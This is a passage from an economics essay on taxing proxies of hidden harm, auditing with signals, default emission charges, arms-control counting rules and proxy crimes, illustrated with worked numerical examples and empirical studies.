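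The argument against a pure output tax is weaker. Franckx and Kampas show that, without monitoring, no output tax can bring emissions to the level a regulator with free information would choose. This is true whenever firms can clean up their production, but it does not establish that monitoring would be worth its cost. Their equations in this part of the comment also omit the link between monitoring and a firm's actual emissions, which they include elsewhere. With the link restored, a pure output tax can still be best if the first bit of monitoring is expensive enough, as Schmutzler and Goulder found.

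The result also requires that declaring more reduce the expected fine and that, at the optimum, a firm's declaration not affect how much an extra unit of real emissions adds to that fine. Franckx and Kampas acknowledge that nothing guarantees fines will meet these conditions. Their requirements exclude one form of fine that Schmutzler and Goulder proposed.

The first measurement is often the most expensive because the regulator has to buy instruments and train staff before it can inspect anybody. Smulders and Vollebergh point out that these fixed costs make the usual method of comparing small changes unreliable. A little monitoring may be worse than none even if a lot is better, so the regulator has to compare complete tax systems. They find that a mix of taxes on emissions and inputs can still be best, but a regulator that uses both must pay the fixed costs of both.

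Risk is another reason to combine taxes. Schmutzler (1996), in *Pollution control with imperfectly observable emissions*, considers a risk-averse firm whose emissions the regulator observes imperfectly, and finds that a mix of output and emissions taxes is usually best. Measurement error makes part of the firm's tax bill random, and doubling the emissions tax quadruples the variance of the bill. A tax on output adds no such risk if the regulator can observe output exactly. According to Schmutzler, the best mix depends on how risk-averse the firm is, how imperfect the monitoring is, and the available technology. The argument matters more for a small firm that one bad reading could ruin than for a large company.

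### How monitoring costs change the tax on the act

If a regulator decides to measure the act, monitoring costs also affect the tax rate it should choose. Studies appear to disagree about whether the tax should be above or below the harm. Polinsky and Shavell find that it should exceed the harm when the government bears a fixed cost for each firm it taxes. Cremer and Gahvari (2002), in *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes*, find that the effective tax should be less than the harm.

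In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms decide whether to engage in the activity and how much of it to do. If the tax equals the harm, every firm that takes part chooses the right level of activity, so a slightly higher tax distorts those levels very little. It also leads a few firms to give up the activity, which saves the administrative cost of taxing them. Raising the tax slightly above the harm is therefore always worthwhile. If instead no firm would leave, the administrative cost would be the same at any rate, and the best tax would equal the harm. If each firm could only do one unit of the activity or none, the best tax would equal the harm plus the whole administrative cost.

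Cremer and Gahvari assume a fixed number of firms in each industry, so a higher tax does not reduce the number the government must monitor. Firms in their model hide some of their emissions, and a larger share when the tax rises. Monitoring costs rise with the tax rate, the share of emissions hidden and the strictness of enforcement. Each further cut in emissions therefore requires more spending on enforcement, so the government should keep the effective tax below the full harm from emissions.

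The effective tax is the amount a firm expects to pay per unit of emissions, including fines. Suppose the official rate is $12 a tonne, firms declare half of their emissions, and the expected fine is $3 per tonne emitted. The effective tax is then $6 + $3 = $9 a tonne. If a tonne does $10 of harm, the official rate is above the harm and the effective tax is below it. Cremer and Gahvari show that this can be true of the best policy. The best rates also generally differ between industries, because monitoring costs differ.

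A tax on the product makes up the difference. If the government can raise general revenue without distorting people's choices, Cremer and Gahvari find that the best product tax equals the uncovered harm per tonne multiplied by the emissions per unit of output. If making one unit emits two tonnes, the product tax in the example is $2. With the $18 of effective emissions tax, customers pay for the full $20 of harm, so they buy the right amount. Firms still clean up too little because each tonne they avoid emitting saves them only $9.

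The two results are consistent because both depend on how the tax affects enforcement spending. The tax on the act should be higher than the harm if raising it would reduce that spending, and lower than the harm if raising it would increase spending. Polinsky and Shavell get both outcomes in one model when the government's costs depend on how much tax it collects. With harm of $5 and a cost of 50 cents for each dollar of revenue, the best tax is $6.67 in one of their examples and $1.09 in another. In the first, firms cut back so much that a higher tax brings in less revenue and so costs less to administer. In the second, firms respond much less, so a lower tax reduces revenue and the cost of collecting it.

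Stranlund and colleagues also take the number of firms as fixed, and they too find that monitoring costs pull the best tax down. A higher tax makes under-reporting more tempting, so the regulator has to audit more often. In the notation of the worked cases, a regulator that audits just enough to keep a party honest spends ct/F on it, and the best tax on the party's activity is

**t = k − bc/F.**

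With a harm rate of 2, b equal to 1, an audit cost of 5 and a penalty of 10 per undeclared unit, the best tax is 1.5, and the regulator audits 15% of parties instead of the 20% needed with a tax of 2. The tax should be lower still for parties that are harder to monitor or that find it harder to cut back. Stranlund and colleagues warn that this may encourage firms to make themselves harder to monitor. The formula also depends on a limit to the penalty. If the fine is always ten times the tax, auditing a tenth of the parties is enough at any tax rate, and this reason for a lower tax disappears.

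Stranlund and colleagues disagree with Cremer and Gahvari about whether the regulator should tolerate evasion. If a firm faces a tax of $12 a tonne and an expected penalty of $9 for each undeclared tonne, it declares nothing and limits its emissions as if the tax were $9. Cutting the tax to $9 leaves its emissions unchanged but makes it willing to report honestly, which saves the expense of punishing it. Stranlund and colleagues therefore recommend full compliance, except possibly where a visible trace of emissions, such as smoke, can guide inspections. They assume that honest taxpayers pay without a dispute and that each undeclared unit adds the same amount to the expected penalty.

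### Conditions that favour a proxy charge

A proxy charge can lower total cost even if some of the conditions below don't hold. Each condition reduces the added benefit of measurement, raises its cost, or makes the proxy charge cheaper to run. If only some of them hold, combining a proxy charge with limited measurement may be better than either policy alone.

| Condition | Supporting result |
| --- | --- |
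| Harm per unit of the proxy varies little between parties | Measuring adds only Var(k)/2b per party, which must be less than the extra cost of measuring |
| Parties have few ways to reduce harm except by using less of the proxy | Second condition in Schmutzler and Goulder for a pure output tax |
| Parties have similar harm rates, and people can easily replace the product | Third condition in Schmutzler and Goulder; the worked cases show the opposite effect if harm rates differ |
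| Measurement is expensive, especially at the start | First condition in Schmutzler and Goulder; fixed costs in Smulders and Vollebergh |
| Readings are inaccurate and the parties dislike risk | Schmutzler on risk-averse firms, which supports at least a partial output tax |
| The law limits penalties for false reports, so honest reporting requires frequent audits | Audit rate of t/F, from the compliance condition in Stranlund and colleagues |
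| The regulator can collect the charge from few payers or through an existing tax | Smulders and Vollebergh on the sources of administrative cost |
| A tax on the act would push it into places that are hard to police | Fullerton and colleagues on hazardous waste |

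## Using the signal to choose whom to inspect

A regulator that measures the hidden act can still save money by using a signal to choose which parties to inspect. A party then pays only if an inspection reveals a violation. This method also suits conduct that the law forbids outright, where a charge per unit would make little sense.

### How much targeting saves

In the earlier example, 100 sites each gain 1 from a violation, face a penalty of 10 and cost 1 to inspect. Random inspection deters all of them with 10 visits per period. The regulator now also has a cheap signal, available before the inspectors decide where to go. It flags a share d of the sites that violate (the *detection rate*) and a share f of the sites that comply (the *false-alarm rate*). The regulator inspects each flagged site with probability q and does not inspect the others.

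A violator pays the penalty only if the signal flags it and an inspector then visits, which happens with probability qd. Deterrence therefore requires

q × d × F ≥ g,

and the lowest rate that works is q = g/(dF). At that rate all n sites comply, the signal flags nf of them, and inspectors make nqf visits. Random inspection takes ng/F visits, so

**cost of targeted inspection ÷ cost of random inspection = f/d.**

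With d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the regulator inspects 12.5% of flagged sites. The signal flags 10 of the 100 compliant sites, so inspectors make 1.25 visits per period instead of 10.

The signal does not have to be very accurate. One that misses half the violators and flags a quarter of the compliant sites still halves the cost. The ratio does not depend on the penalty or the gain, so the signal saves the same proportion whether fines are large or small.

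### Setting the threshold

The formula holds only if d is at least g/F (10% in the example), because the regulator cannot inspect a flagged site with a probability above 1. Suppose a signal catches only 5% of violators and flags 0.5% of compliant sites. Even if inspectors visit every flagged site, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the gain from violating, so every site violates.

The regulator can make up the difference by also inspecting about 5.3% of the unflagged sites at random, which brings the total to 5.7 visits per period. That is more than the formula gives but well below 10. Doubling the penalty to 20 would lower the required detection rate to 5%, so inspecting only the flagged sites would be enough, at half a visit per period.

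The regulator can often change d as well. Many signals are readings on a scale, such as the amount of petrol a driver buys, and the regulator chooses how high a reading must be to count as suspicious. Lowering this threshold catches more violators but also raises more false alarms. The table assumes that readings from compliant and violating sites follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 80% and 10% used above.

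| Violators flagged (d) | Compliant sites flagged (f) | Flagged sites inspected (q) | Visits per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 20% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.03 |

Flagging only the most extreme readings and inspecting all of them takes the fewest visits, but it would be unwise to rely on this policy, shown in the last row. It depends on the exact shape of the curves far from their centres, where a regulator has few observations and a handful of faulty meters could produce more extreme readings than the curves imply. It also leaves no margin for error. If the true detection rate is 9% instead of 10%, every site violates, and the regulator has no more flagged sites to inspect. With the threshold in the first row, a regulator that is unsure of d can inspect 15% of flagged sites instead of 12.5%. This takes 1.5 visits and still deters violations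 if the detection rate is as low as 67%.

### Which signals are worth using

The ratio f/d is below 1 whenever violators are more likely than compliant sites to trigger the signal. This is a simple case of the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström set out in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). He studied an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works and pays according to results. Adding a second measure to the contract is worthwhile if it provides information about effort that the results do not. Otherwise it only makes pay more random.

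The principle also applies to a second signal. Suppose it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, and the two signals' errors are unrelated. Then 64% of violators and 1% of compliant sites are flagged by both, and the inspection burden falls from 1.25 visits to about 0.16. A second signal that duplicates the first, such as a driver's card payments alongside the petrol station's receipts, does not reduce the burden.

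To help deter violations, the signal must also depend on what the party does. If a regulator flags every site in an industry with a bad record, each site stays flagged whether or not it complies, so d equals f for that site and the flag saves no inspections. Similarly, Stranlund and colleagues find that a regulator enforcing an emissions tax cannot reduce its monitoring by basing audits on its own prior estimate of a firm's emissions, because the firm cannot influence that estimate. Fixed characteristics can still help if they show which parties gain more from violating and so need more frequent inspection.

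Holmström's principle treats the signal as free. If reading the signal costs s per site, the regulator does not have to read it everywhere. It can read the signal at a random 12.5% of sites and inspect every site that it flags. A violator then faces the same chance of being caught as before, and inspectors still make 1.25 visits, but the regulator buys 12.5 readings instead of 100. Working through the costs in general, the signal beats random inspection when

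**s < (d − f)c,**

which in the example means a price below 0.7 per reading. If the regulator insisted on reading the signal at every site, the price would have to be below 0.0875.

Menichini and Simmons (2008), in *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad*, reach a similar conclusion for a lender that cannot see how much a borrower's project has earned. The lender can buy a signal of the likely earnings, such as a credit rating, and can audit the borrower at a further cost. If the project is worth funding whatever the signal shows, the lender should buy the signal only after agreeing the contract, and sometimes only at random. When a borrower reports low earnings, the lender should always audit if the signal was good and never if it was bad. If the signal is free, random auditing works equally well.

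In Holmström's model the signal affects pay directly. A regulator could likewise fine every flagged site without inspecting any. Violating would raise a site's chance of a fine by d − f, or 70 percentage points, so a fine of about 1.43 would deter violations. The regulator would save the cost of 1.25 visits, but every period ten compliant sites would pay fines totaling about 14.3. Under targeted inspection, a false alarm leads at most to a visit, which clears the site.

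### Inspections that find nothing

When deterrence works, all 100 sites comply, but the signal still flags ten of them, and inspectors find no violations there. Even if one site did violate, the signal would flag it 80% of the time and would also flag about ten compliant sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 7% chance of being the violator.

The share of inspections that find a violation is therefore a poor measure of how well targeting works. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticises the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, for choosing sites by injury rate alone. It reports that this method sends inspectors to many fully compliant firms and misses many violators. Missing violators is a concern, but visiting compliant firms may not be, since a regulator that deters all violations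 would visit only compliant firms.

The result of 1.25 visits assumes that the regulator can commit in advance to inspections it will not want to carry out. A rational inspector would rather not pay for visits that are certain to find nothing, but without inspections the sites have no reason to comply.

Without that commitment, the inspectors and the sites are in what game theorists call an inspection game. If no site violated, the inspectors would stop visiting, and then every site would violate. If every site violated, the inspectors would visit every flagged site, and the sites would do better to comply. In equilibrium, some sites violate and the inspectors visit some of the flagged sites, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

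Let B be what the inspectorate gains from catching one violator, and v the share of sites that violate. Inspecting a flagged site is just worth its cost when the chance of finding a violation there equals c/B. Among flagged sites, violators and compliant sites are in the ratio vd to (1 − v)f, which gives

**v ÷ (1 − v) = (f/d) × c ÷ (B − c).**

If B is 10, random inspection leaves 10% of sites violating. Using the signal lowers the share to about 1.4%, because the ratio f/d now reduces the odds of a violation as well as the cost of inspection. The signal cannot reduce violations to zero, because inspectors would then have no reason to act on it.

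The penalty F does not appear in this formula. If the inspectorate gains nothing from a larger fine, raising the fine reduces inspections but leaves the violation rate unchanged. A larger fine reduces violations if the inspectorate keeps the money, because B then rises with the fine.

Few regulators are likely to be this short-sighted. Stranlund and colleagues defend their assumption of commitment by pointing to the American trading programmes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, where enforcement achieved full or nearly full compliance. A fixed inspection budget also helps, because an agency that already employs inspectors has to send them somewhere. Taking the choice of sites away from the inspectors helps too. In the OSHA programme discussed below, a local office entered the number of sites it expected to be able to inspect, and software drew that number at random from a list. The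 office had to finish those sites before it could draw more.

A regulator finds it harder to commit to a policy that involves randomising in private, because nobody outside can check whether it did so. When Menichini and Simmons drop the assumption that the lender can commit, the lender can no longer collect the signal at random and has to follow a fixed rule.

### Small violations

*Should We Impose Emissions Taxes That Firms Evade?* (Stranlund 2010) finds that observable traces of emissions do not reduce the monitoring needed to make a firm comply fully, which appears to contradict the f/d formula. The results differ because Stranlund's firms can evade a little, whereas each of the 100 sites either violates or does not.

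To see why this matters, let a site choose a violation of any size x between 0 and 1. It gains x, and an inspector who finds the violation imposes a fine of 10x. The signal flags a compliant site 10% of the time and a full violator 80% of the time, with the chance rising steadily in between. If inspectors visit 12.5% of flagged sites, a violation of size x is worth

x − 0.125 × (0.1 + 0.7x) × 10x = 0.875x(1 − x).

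A site still gains nothing from a full violation, but it gains 0.22 from one half that size, so every site commits the smaller violation. A very small violation hardly changes the signal, so d is almost equal to f and the saving disappears. To deter violations of every size, the regulator has to inspect all ten flagged sites, which takes as many visits as random inspection.

A fine of 10 for any violation would restore the saving in this example, but it would punish trivial violations as heavily as serious ones. Stranlund's result covers fines that start from zero and rise with the amount evaded.

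The alternative is to tolerate some violation. Stranlund and colleagues prove that a regulator can get the same expected emissions from a firm with less monitoring only if the chance of detection rises with the firm's actual emissions and the regulator expects the firm to evade some of its tax. This is the exception to their general finding in favour of full compliance. In the example above, 45% of the half-violating sites trigger the signal, so inspectors make 5.6 visits per period instead of 10. But every visit now finds a violation that the regulator has to prove and punish, and firms may contest the fines. Stranlund and colleagues' model does not guarantee that the saving exceeds this cost, and they expect useful traces to exist for only some kinds of emissions.

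Stranlund adds that tolerating evasion can also reduce monitoring when courts are more likely to punish larger violations, or when the firm's manager dislikes risk. He still thinks full compliance will often be the better aim. A regulator that relies on traces of emissions cannot know in advance how many audits it will have to make, while the constant audit rate that secures full compliance depends only on the tax, the fine and the chance that a court imposes it.

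### Signals of income in tax audits

Declared income is a natural first signal for tax authorities. A low declaration may come from a poor taxpayer or from a rich one who is hiding income, so an authority that wants to raise revenue concentrates its audits on low declarations. This favours the rich, an effect economists call *regressive bias*. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, and the authority audits declarations below 50 often enough to make them honest but never audits declarations of 50 or more. Somebody who earns 50 pays 15, or 30% of their income, while somebody who earns 100 declares 50 and also pays 15, or 15% of their income.

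*Auditing with Signals* (Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo, 2000; published in *Economica* in 2002) assumes that the authority can commit to an audit strategy and also has a free signal correlated with true income. Its main result is that the regressive bias may turn into a progressive one.

Occupation could serve as such a signal. Suppose the authority stops auditing clerks who declare at least 40 and surgeons who declare at least 100. A clerk who earns 50 declares 40 and pays 24% of their income in tax, while a surgeon who earns 100 declares all of it and pays 30%. The richer taxpayer now pays the larger share of income, but the old bias remains within each occupation. A clerk who earns 100, for example, pays only 12%. Using the signal can reverse the bias between occupations, depending on how closely the signal follows income and how the authority divides its audits between groups.

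A tax agency can't use declared income to find people who file no return. *Auditing ghosts by prosperity signals* models an agency that looks for these "ghosts" by signs of wealth, such as high-quality housing. Ghosts like good houses but may choose worse ones to avoid attention. In the model, either auditing by this signal or auditing non-filers blindly can collect more net tax, depending on the conditions.

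Using the signal to choose whom to audit can work worse than auditing blindly. Suppose a ghost values a good house at 2 more than a modest one and would lose 10 in an audit. If the agency audits only the owners of good houses, it can audit up to one in five of them before ghosts start to move. Above that rate, all the ghosts choose modest houses, so the agency finds none of them, and they give up the houses they preferred without paying any tax. Blind auditing gives them no reason to move, so the agency can audit more intensively, although it also visits many people from whom it can collect little.

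*A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (Fišar, Krčál, Špalek and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Brno that tested audits with and without a signal of income. In each of 30 rounds, 200 participants, mostly students, received an income between 0 and 200 Czech crowns and chose how much to declare. They paid 60% of what they declared, and anyone caught in an audit lost everything they had not declared. The instructions did not mention tax.

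Some participants faced a 40% chance of audit whatever they declared. The rest played in groups of five, and their chance of audit depended on how they compared with the other four. Without a signal, it rose as a participant's declared income fell further below the others' average. With a signal, it rose by four percentage points for every ten crowns by which the amount a participant had hidden exceeded the others' average. The expected number of audits was the same in all three versions. The averages below come from the last 15 rounds.

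| | Random audits | Audits based on declarations | Audits with a signal of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average income | 100.70 | 101.21 | 97.64 |
| Average declared income | 52.91 | 63.49 | 70.88 |
| Expected revenue per person | 50.86 | 52.51 | 55.42 |
| Inequality after tax (Gini coefficient) | 0.363 | 0.347 | 0.293 |

Choosing whom to audit by comparing participants' declarations raised compliance without any extra audits, and adding the signal raised it further. The second increase is only weakly significant in the raw averages but is clearer after controlling for income. Without the signal, the regressive bias appeared again, with poorer participants facing more audits than richer ones, and revenue and inequality did not differ significantly from their levels under random auditing. Adding the signal shifted audits towards richer participants, raised revenue and reduced inequality.

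These results probably overstate how well a real signal would work. The computer based each participant's chance of audit on the amount they had actually hidden, and the remaining randomness represented errors in the authority's information. A real signal could be wrong in the same direction for whole groups of taxpayers. The computer also always carried out the announced audits, so the experiment does not test whether an authority would keep its commitment.

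The participants were also more honest than the deterrence condition predicts. With a 40% chance of losing a hidden crown and a 60% tax on a declared one, a risk-neutral person would declare nothing under random audits, but participants declared about half their income. Fišar and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. They suggest that an authority could spend up to the extra revenue, about three crowns per person here, on better information. That limit is sensible for a treasury, but most of the extra revenue is a transfer, so the information may be worth less to society unless society also values the fall in inequality.

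### Targeting workplace inspections

The best field evidence comes from OSHA. The agency and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose many of its sites through its Site-Specific Targeting programme. It surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Many local offices could not inspect a whole list, so software selected some of the sites at random.

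Using that random selection, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares workplaces that OSHA assigned to inspection with similar ones that it did not. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The paper then uses machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the same number of workplaces, but choosing those with the largest predicted reduction, could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade studied.

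OSHA's signal was weak partly because its lists relied on injury rates from two years earlier, and a workplace that had a bad year then may not be especially dangerous now. The programme also ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, whereas the study counts the injuries prevented, so part of the gain probably comes from inspecting larger workplaces. When Johnson and colleagues trained their models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those from 2007 to 2010, the benefits were similar, so the predictions do not seem to depend on hindsight.

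The benefits measured in the study came from the inspections themselves, and the study does not show that targeting deters violations. A workplace just above the cutoff for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. If the threat of inspection improved safety, workplaces above the cutoff should have had fewer injuries even when no inspector came. Johnson and colleagues found no such difference, and their most precise comparison makes a fall of more than about 4% unlikely.

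This is less damaging to the theory than it may seem. The f/d saving requires parties to know that a violation makes an inspection more likely, even if they do not know the exact rule. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to the risk. The secrecy had one advantage, in that Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces adjusted their reported injuries to stay just below the cutoff. OSHA also checked some of the reports and sent inspectors to a few workplaces that had reported very low injury rates or had not answered the survey.

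If inspections work mainly through the visit itself, the regulator should inspect the sites where a visit changes the most, which may not be those where violations are most common. Deterrence can lead to a similar conclusion when the budget is too small to deter every site. Suppose half of the 100 sites gain 1 from violating, the other half gain 3, and the regulator can afford five random inspections. It can deter all 50 sites that gain 1 or only 16 of those that gain 3. If every violation does the same harm, it should concentrate on the sites that gain 1. *Optimal enforcement policy and firms’ emissions and compliance with environmental taxes* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2006) finds that an agency trying to minimise pollution should give priority to the firms that gain least from polluting, and to those whose emissions an audit is most likely to uncover.

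OSHA still selects workplaces mainly by their injury records. Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program* reports that under the revised criteria, inspectors may visit workplaces that had high injury rates in 2023 or whose rates rose between 2021 and 2023. Rising rates may indicate current hazards better than a single old rate does, but neither criterion predicts how much a workplace would improve after a visit.

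## Presumptions, counting rules and proxy offences

When a signal only guides inspectors, an innocent party faces little more than an inspection. The law can go further and attach the consequence to the proxy itself. In the petrol example, a *rebuttable presumption* treats a driver who buys too much petrol as a violator unless a test of the car shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act uses this form for models trained with very large amounts of compute. Under a *conclusive presumption*, the driver counts as a violator whatever a test would show. The legislature could also make buying that much petrol an offence in its own right, and a court would then not consider emissions. A conclusive presumption, by contrast, is still presented as a measure of emissions, so critics can show where it miscounts and ask for a better rule.

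### Charging the average until a party proves its own rate

A default emission charge is a rebuttable presumption: polluters pay for an assumed amount of emissions unless they prove they emit less. The economist Gunnar Eskeland called such charges presumptive. His study of cars in Mexico City, *A Presumptive Pigovian Tax* (1994), combines a petrol tax with emission standards to imitate a fee on emissions that nobody can measure car by car.

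Sweden's tax on nitrogen oxides uses a fixed, high default rate, which a firm can rebut by measuring its emissions. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, propose a default that changes with the group of firms it covers. Any firm may pay for a verified measurement and then pay tax on its own emissions. The remaining firms pay a tax on output, set at their group's average emission rate.

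Suppose five sites have harm rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each would use 10 units of the proxy without a charge, and uses one unit less for every 1 added to the charge. The regulator knows the average harm rate is 3, but not which site has which rate, so it starts with a default charge of 3. A measurement costs 2.

At the default charge, the cleanest site uses 7 units. Proving its harm rate would save it 14 in tax on those units, and it would gain another 2 by using two more, so a measurement is worth 16 to it. For the site with a harm rate of 2, a measurement is worth 7.5. Both sites pay for one. The three remaining sites have an average harm rate of 4, so the regulator raises the default charge to 4. The site with a harm rate of 3 had no reason to prove its rate at first, but a measurement is now worth 6.5 to it.

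| Step | Default charge | Harm rates of the sites that now prove them | Average harm rate of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

The dirtiest site ends up alone and pays its true rate of 5 without being measured. Economists call this process *unravelling*. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) describes it in voluntary agreements between firms and a regulator. Each clean firm that certifies its pollution to get a tax rebate leaves a dirtier group behind.

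The regulator needs little information beyond the total harm, which it can estimate, for example, from pollution levels in the surrounding air. It can then subtract the harm from certified firms, work out the average for the rest and announce the next default. Cicala and colleagues prove that these steps settle at a single level of certification if prices stay fixed and the gap between a firm's emission rate and the average of all dirtier firms narrows as the firm's own rate rises. Certified firms also have a reason to clean up, as they would under any tax on measured harm.

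### When unravelling stops early

If a measurement costs 5 instead of 2, the site with a harm rate of 4 does not buy one at the third step, because it would gain only about 2.9. The process stops there, and the two dirtiest sites each pay 4.5. If a measurement costs 7, the process stops one step sooner and three sites each pay 4.

Society is often better off when unravelling stops early. Charging all five sites their own rates, rather than charging everyone 3, is worth 5 to society. Even at 2 each, the four measurements cost 8, so complete unravelling leaves society 3 worse off than no certification. The best outcome is for only the cleanest site to prove its rate, which is worth 2.5 and costs 2. The sites buy more measurements than that because, as before, most of what each one saves is tax that falls on others.

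Cicala and colleagues therefore recommend a fee for certification whenever measuring is costly. The fee equals the tax that the last firm to certify would otherwise save on its existing output. In the example, a fee of 10 on top of the measurement cost is enough. The cleanest site still gains 16 and pays 12. The default rises to 3.5, at which the next site would gain about 10.9, so it stays where it is. (If firms can also clean up, certification is worth more to society than these figures suggest.)

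False certificates do a different kind of damage, because they shift charges onto other sites. Cicala and colleagues consider only verified reports, but the same arithmetic applies without verification. Suppose the dirtiest site buys a false certificate for a harm rate of 1 at the first step. The five true rates add up to 15 and the certificates account for only 4, so the regulator attributes the other 11 to the two remaining sites and charges each of them 5.5, though their true rates are 3 and 4. If they prove those rates, the certified total comes to 11 instead of 15, and the regulator learns that somebody has lied but not who. Or they might decide that a false certificate is cheaper. Once the regulator stops believing certificates, it has to charge everyone the average again.

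### Estimates for methane and steel

Oil and gas wells suit the scheme because some leak far more methane than others and measuring the leaks is cheap. Cicala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of sites produced 70% of emissions. For wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico, they estimate that an output tax would reduce methane by about 4%. Their exact calculation for a tax on emissions gives a reduction of 54%, or 1.14 million tonnes out of 2.11 million, while their headline estimate of 80% comes from an approximation. The estimated gain to society from the emissions tax is $1.2 billion over the life of the wells, compared with $0.06 billion from the output tax. A methane camera costs around $1,000 per well, so they expect nearly every operator to certify and the voluntary scheme to achieve most of this gain. The estimated gain ranges widely, from $0.6 billion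 to $2.5 billion, though a 2026 edition of the paper still reports significant gains from the methane application.

The results for Brazilian steel are less encouraging. If the rich countries of the OECD taxed carbon and Brazil did not, a charge on imported steel at the average Brazilian emission rate would be worth $714 million. Adding certification without a fee lowers this to $692 million, while adding certification with the best fee raises it to $866 million. A global carbon tax would achieve $1,212 million. Certification is less effective here because a dirty steelmaker can avoid the default charge by selling at home, where it pays nothing. As clean producers move into exports, dirty ones expand to supply Brazil. A default charge puts pressure on dirty parties only if they cannot switch to a market without the charge.

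The European Union's border charge on carbon has a similar design. The draft that Cicala and colleagues quote sets the default at the average emissions for each country and product, plus a mark-up. A mark-up makes more firms certify, so it has the opposite effect to the fee that Cicala and colleagues recommend.

### Paying first and recovering the money after an inspection

Joseph Swierzbinski's *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (1994) applies a presumption to inspections. Firms pay in advance and get money back if an inspector visits and clears them.

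This helps when a regulator cannot raise the penalty. For the 100 sites in the earlier example, with a penalty of 10, random inspection takes 10 visits. Suppose the regulator instead collects 0.5 from every site at the start of the period and pays 10 to each site that it inspects and finds compliant. An inspected site is now 20 better off if it complied than if it violated, so five inspections are enough to deter everyone. The five payments use up exactly the 50 collected.

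Compliant sites break even on average, but in any one period 95 of them lose 0.5 and five gain 9.5. The scheme also assumes that every site can afford both the advance payment and a fine of 10, but the firms whose lack of assets created the problem may not be able to.

### Counting rules in arms control

The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on conclusive presumptions. Each side wanted to limit the other's warheads, but satellites could detect silos, submarines and bombers, not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 therefore limited missile launchers, and neither country had to admit inspectors to its bases.

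Launchers were a poor proxy for warheads because both countries learned to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, up from one on earlier Minuteman missiles, but its silo still counted as a single launcher. Each side added thousands of warheads during the 1970s under a limit on launchers. The agreement also ignored missiles in storage.

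Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted towards the limit on multiple-warhead missiles, even if there was proof that a particular one carried a single warhead. This put a country at a disadvantage if it fitted some missiles of that type with single warheads, but neither side had to look inside a missile to count it.

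The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads directly. It counted them by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile and multiplying by the number of missiles. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads and a Soviet SS-18 as ten. A missile could carry fewer warheads than its assigned number but not more, so the count was an upper bound. Inspectors could enforce this by checking a sample of missiles in a small number of inspections each year.

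START let bombers carry more weapons than it counted. It counted a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. It counted each of the first 150 American bombers with such missiles as ten warheads, but allowed each to carry twenty. Together, those 150 bombers could carry 3,000 warheads but count as 1,500. Negotiators deliberately accepted much of this undercount because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. The lenient count encouraged both sides to rely on bombers rather than missiles.

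New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an assigned number, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check. It still counted each bomber as one warhead. The more accurate missile count depended on letting foreign inspectors onto the bases, which neither country had accepted in 1972.

### Making the proxy an offence

In the United States, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000. A depositor who splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report commits a federal crime called *structuring*, punishable by up to five years in prison. This is a crime even if the money is lawful and the depositor has paid all the tax due on it. The law punishes structuring because money launderers and tax evaders do it, and because laundering and evasion are hard to prove.

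*Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2021) defines a proxy crime as harmless conduct that the law punishes only to reduce harm from some other activity. Examples include possessing burglary tools, carrying large sums of cash across a border without declaring them, and structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Driving above a fixed alcohol limit does not qualify, because it is dangerous on average even if some drivers over the limit are safe.

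Bystranowski and Mungan argue that such offences can reduce the underlying crime in three ways. They make the crime less profitable, for example by forcing a drug dealer who cannot bank cash unnoticed to use a costlier method. They let police intervene earlier, such as by arresting a burglar on the way to a house. They also free prosecutors from having to prove the most difficult element of the crime. Bystranowski and Mungan weigh these gains against the harmless conduct that people give up and the cost of enforcement and punishment.

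Suppose, in a simplified version of Bystranowski and Mungan's comparison, that a ban prevents harm of 4 for each criminal among the people affected, inconveniences each innocent person by 1, and costs 0.5 per person to enforce. It is worthwhile only if more than 30% of those people are criminals. If innocent people can comply with an inconvenience of only 0.1, for instance by filling in a form, the threshold falls to about 15%. In their analysis, a ban is also less likely to be worthwhile if it seldom stops crimes before they happen, or if criminals hardly respond to it. They do not estimate any of these quantities for a real offence, so their model can't show whether the structuring law is worthwhile.

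### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

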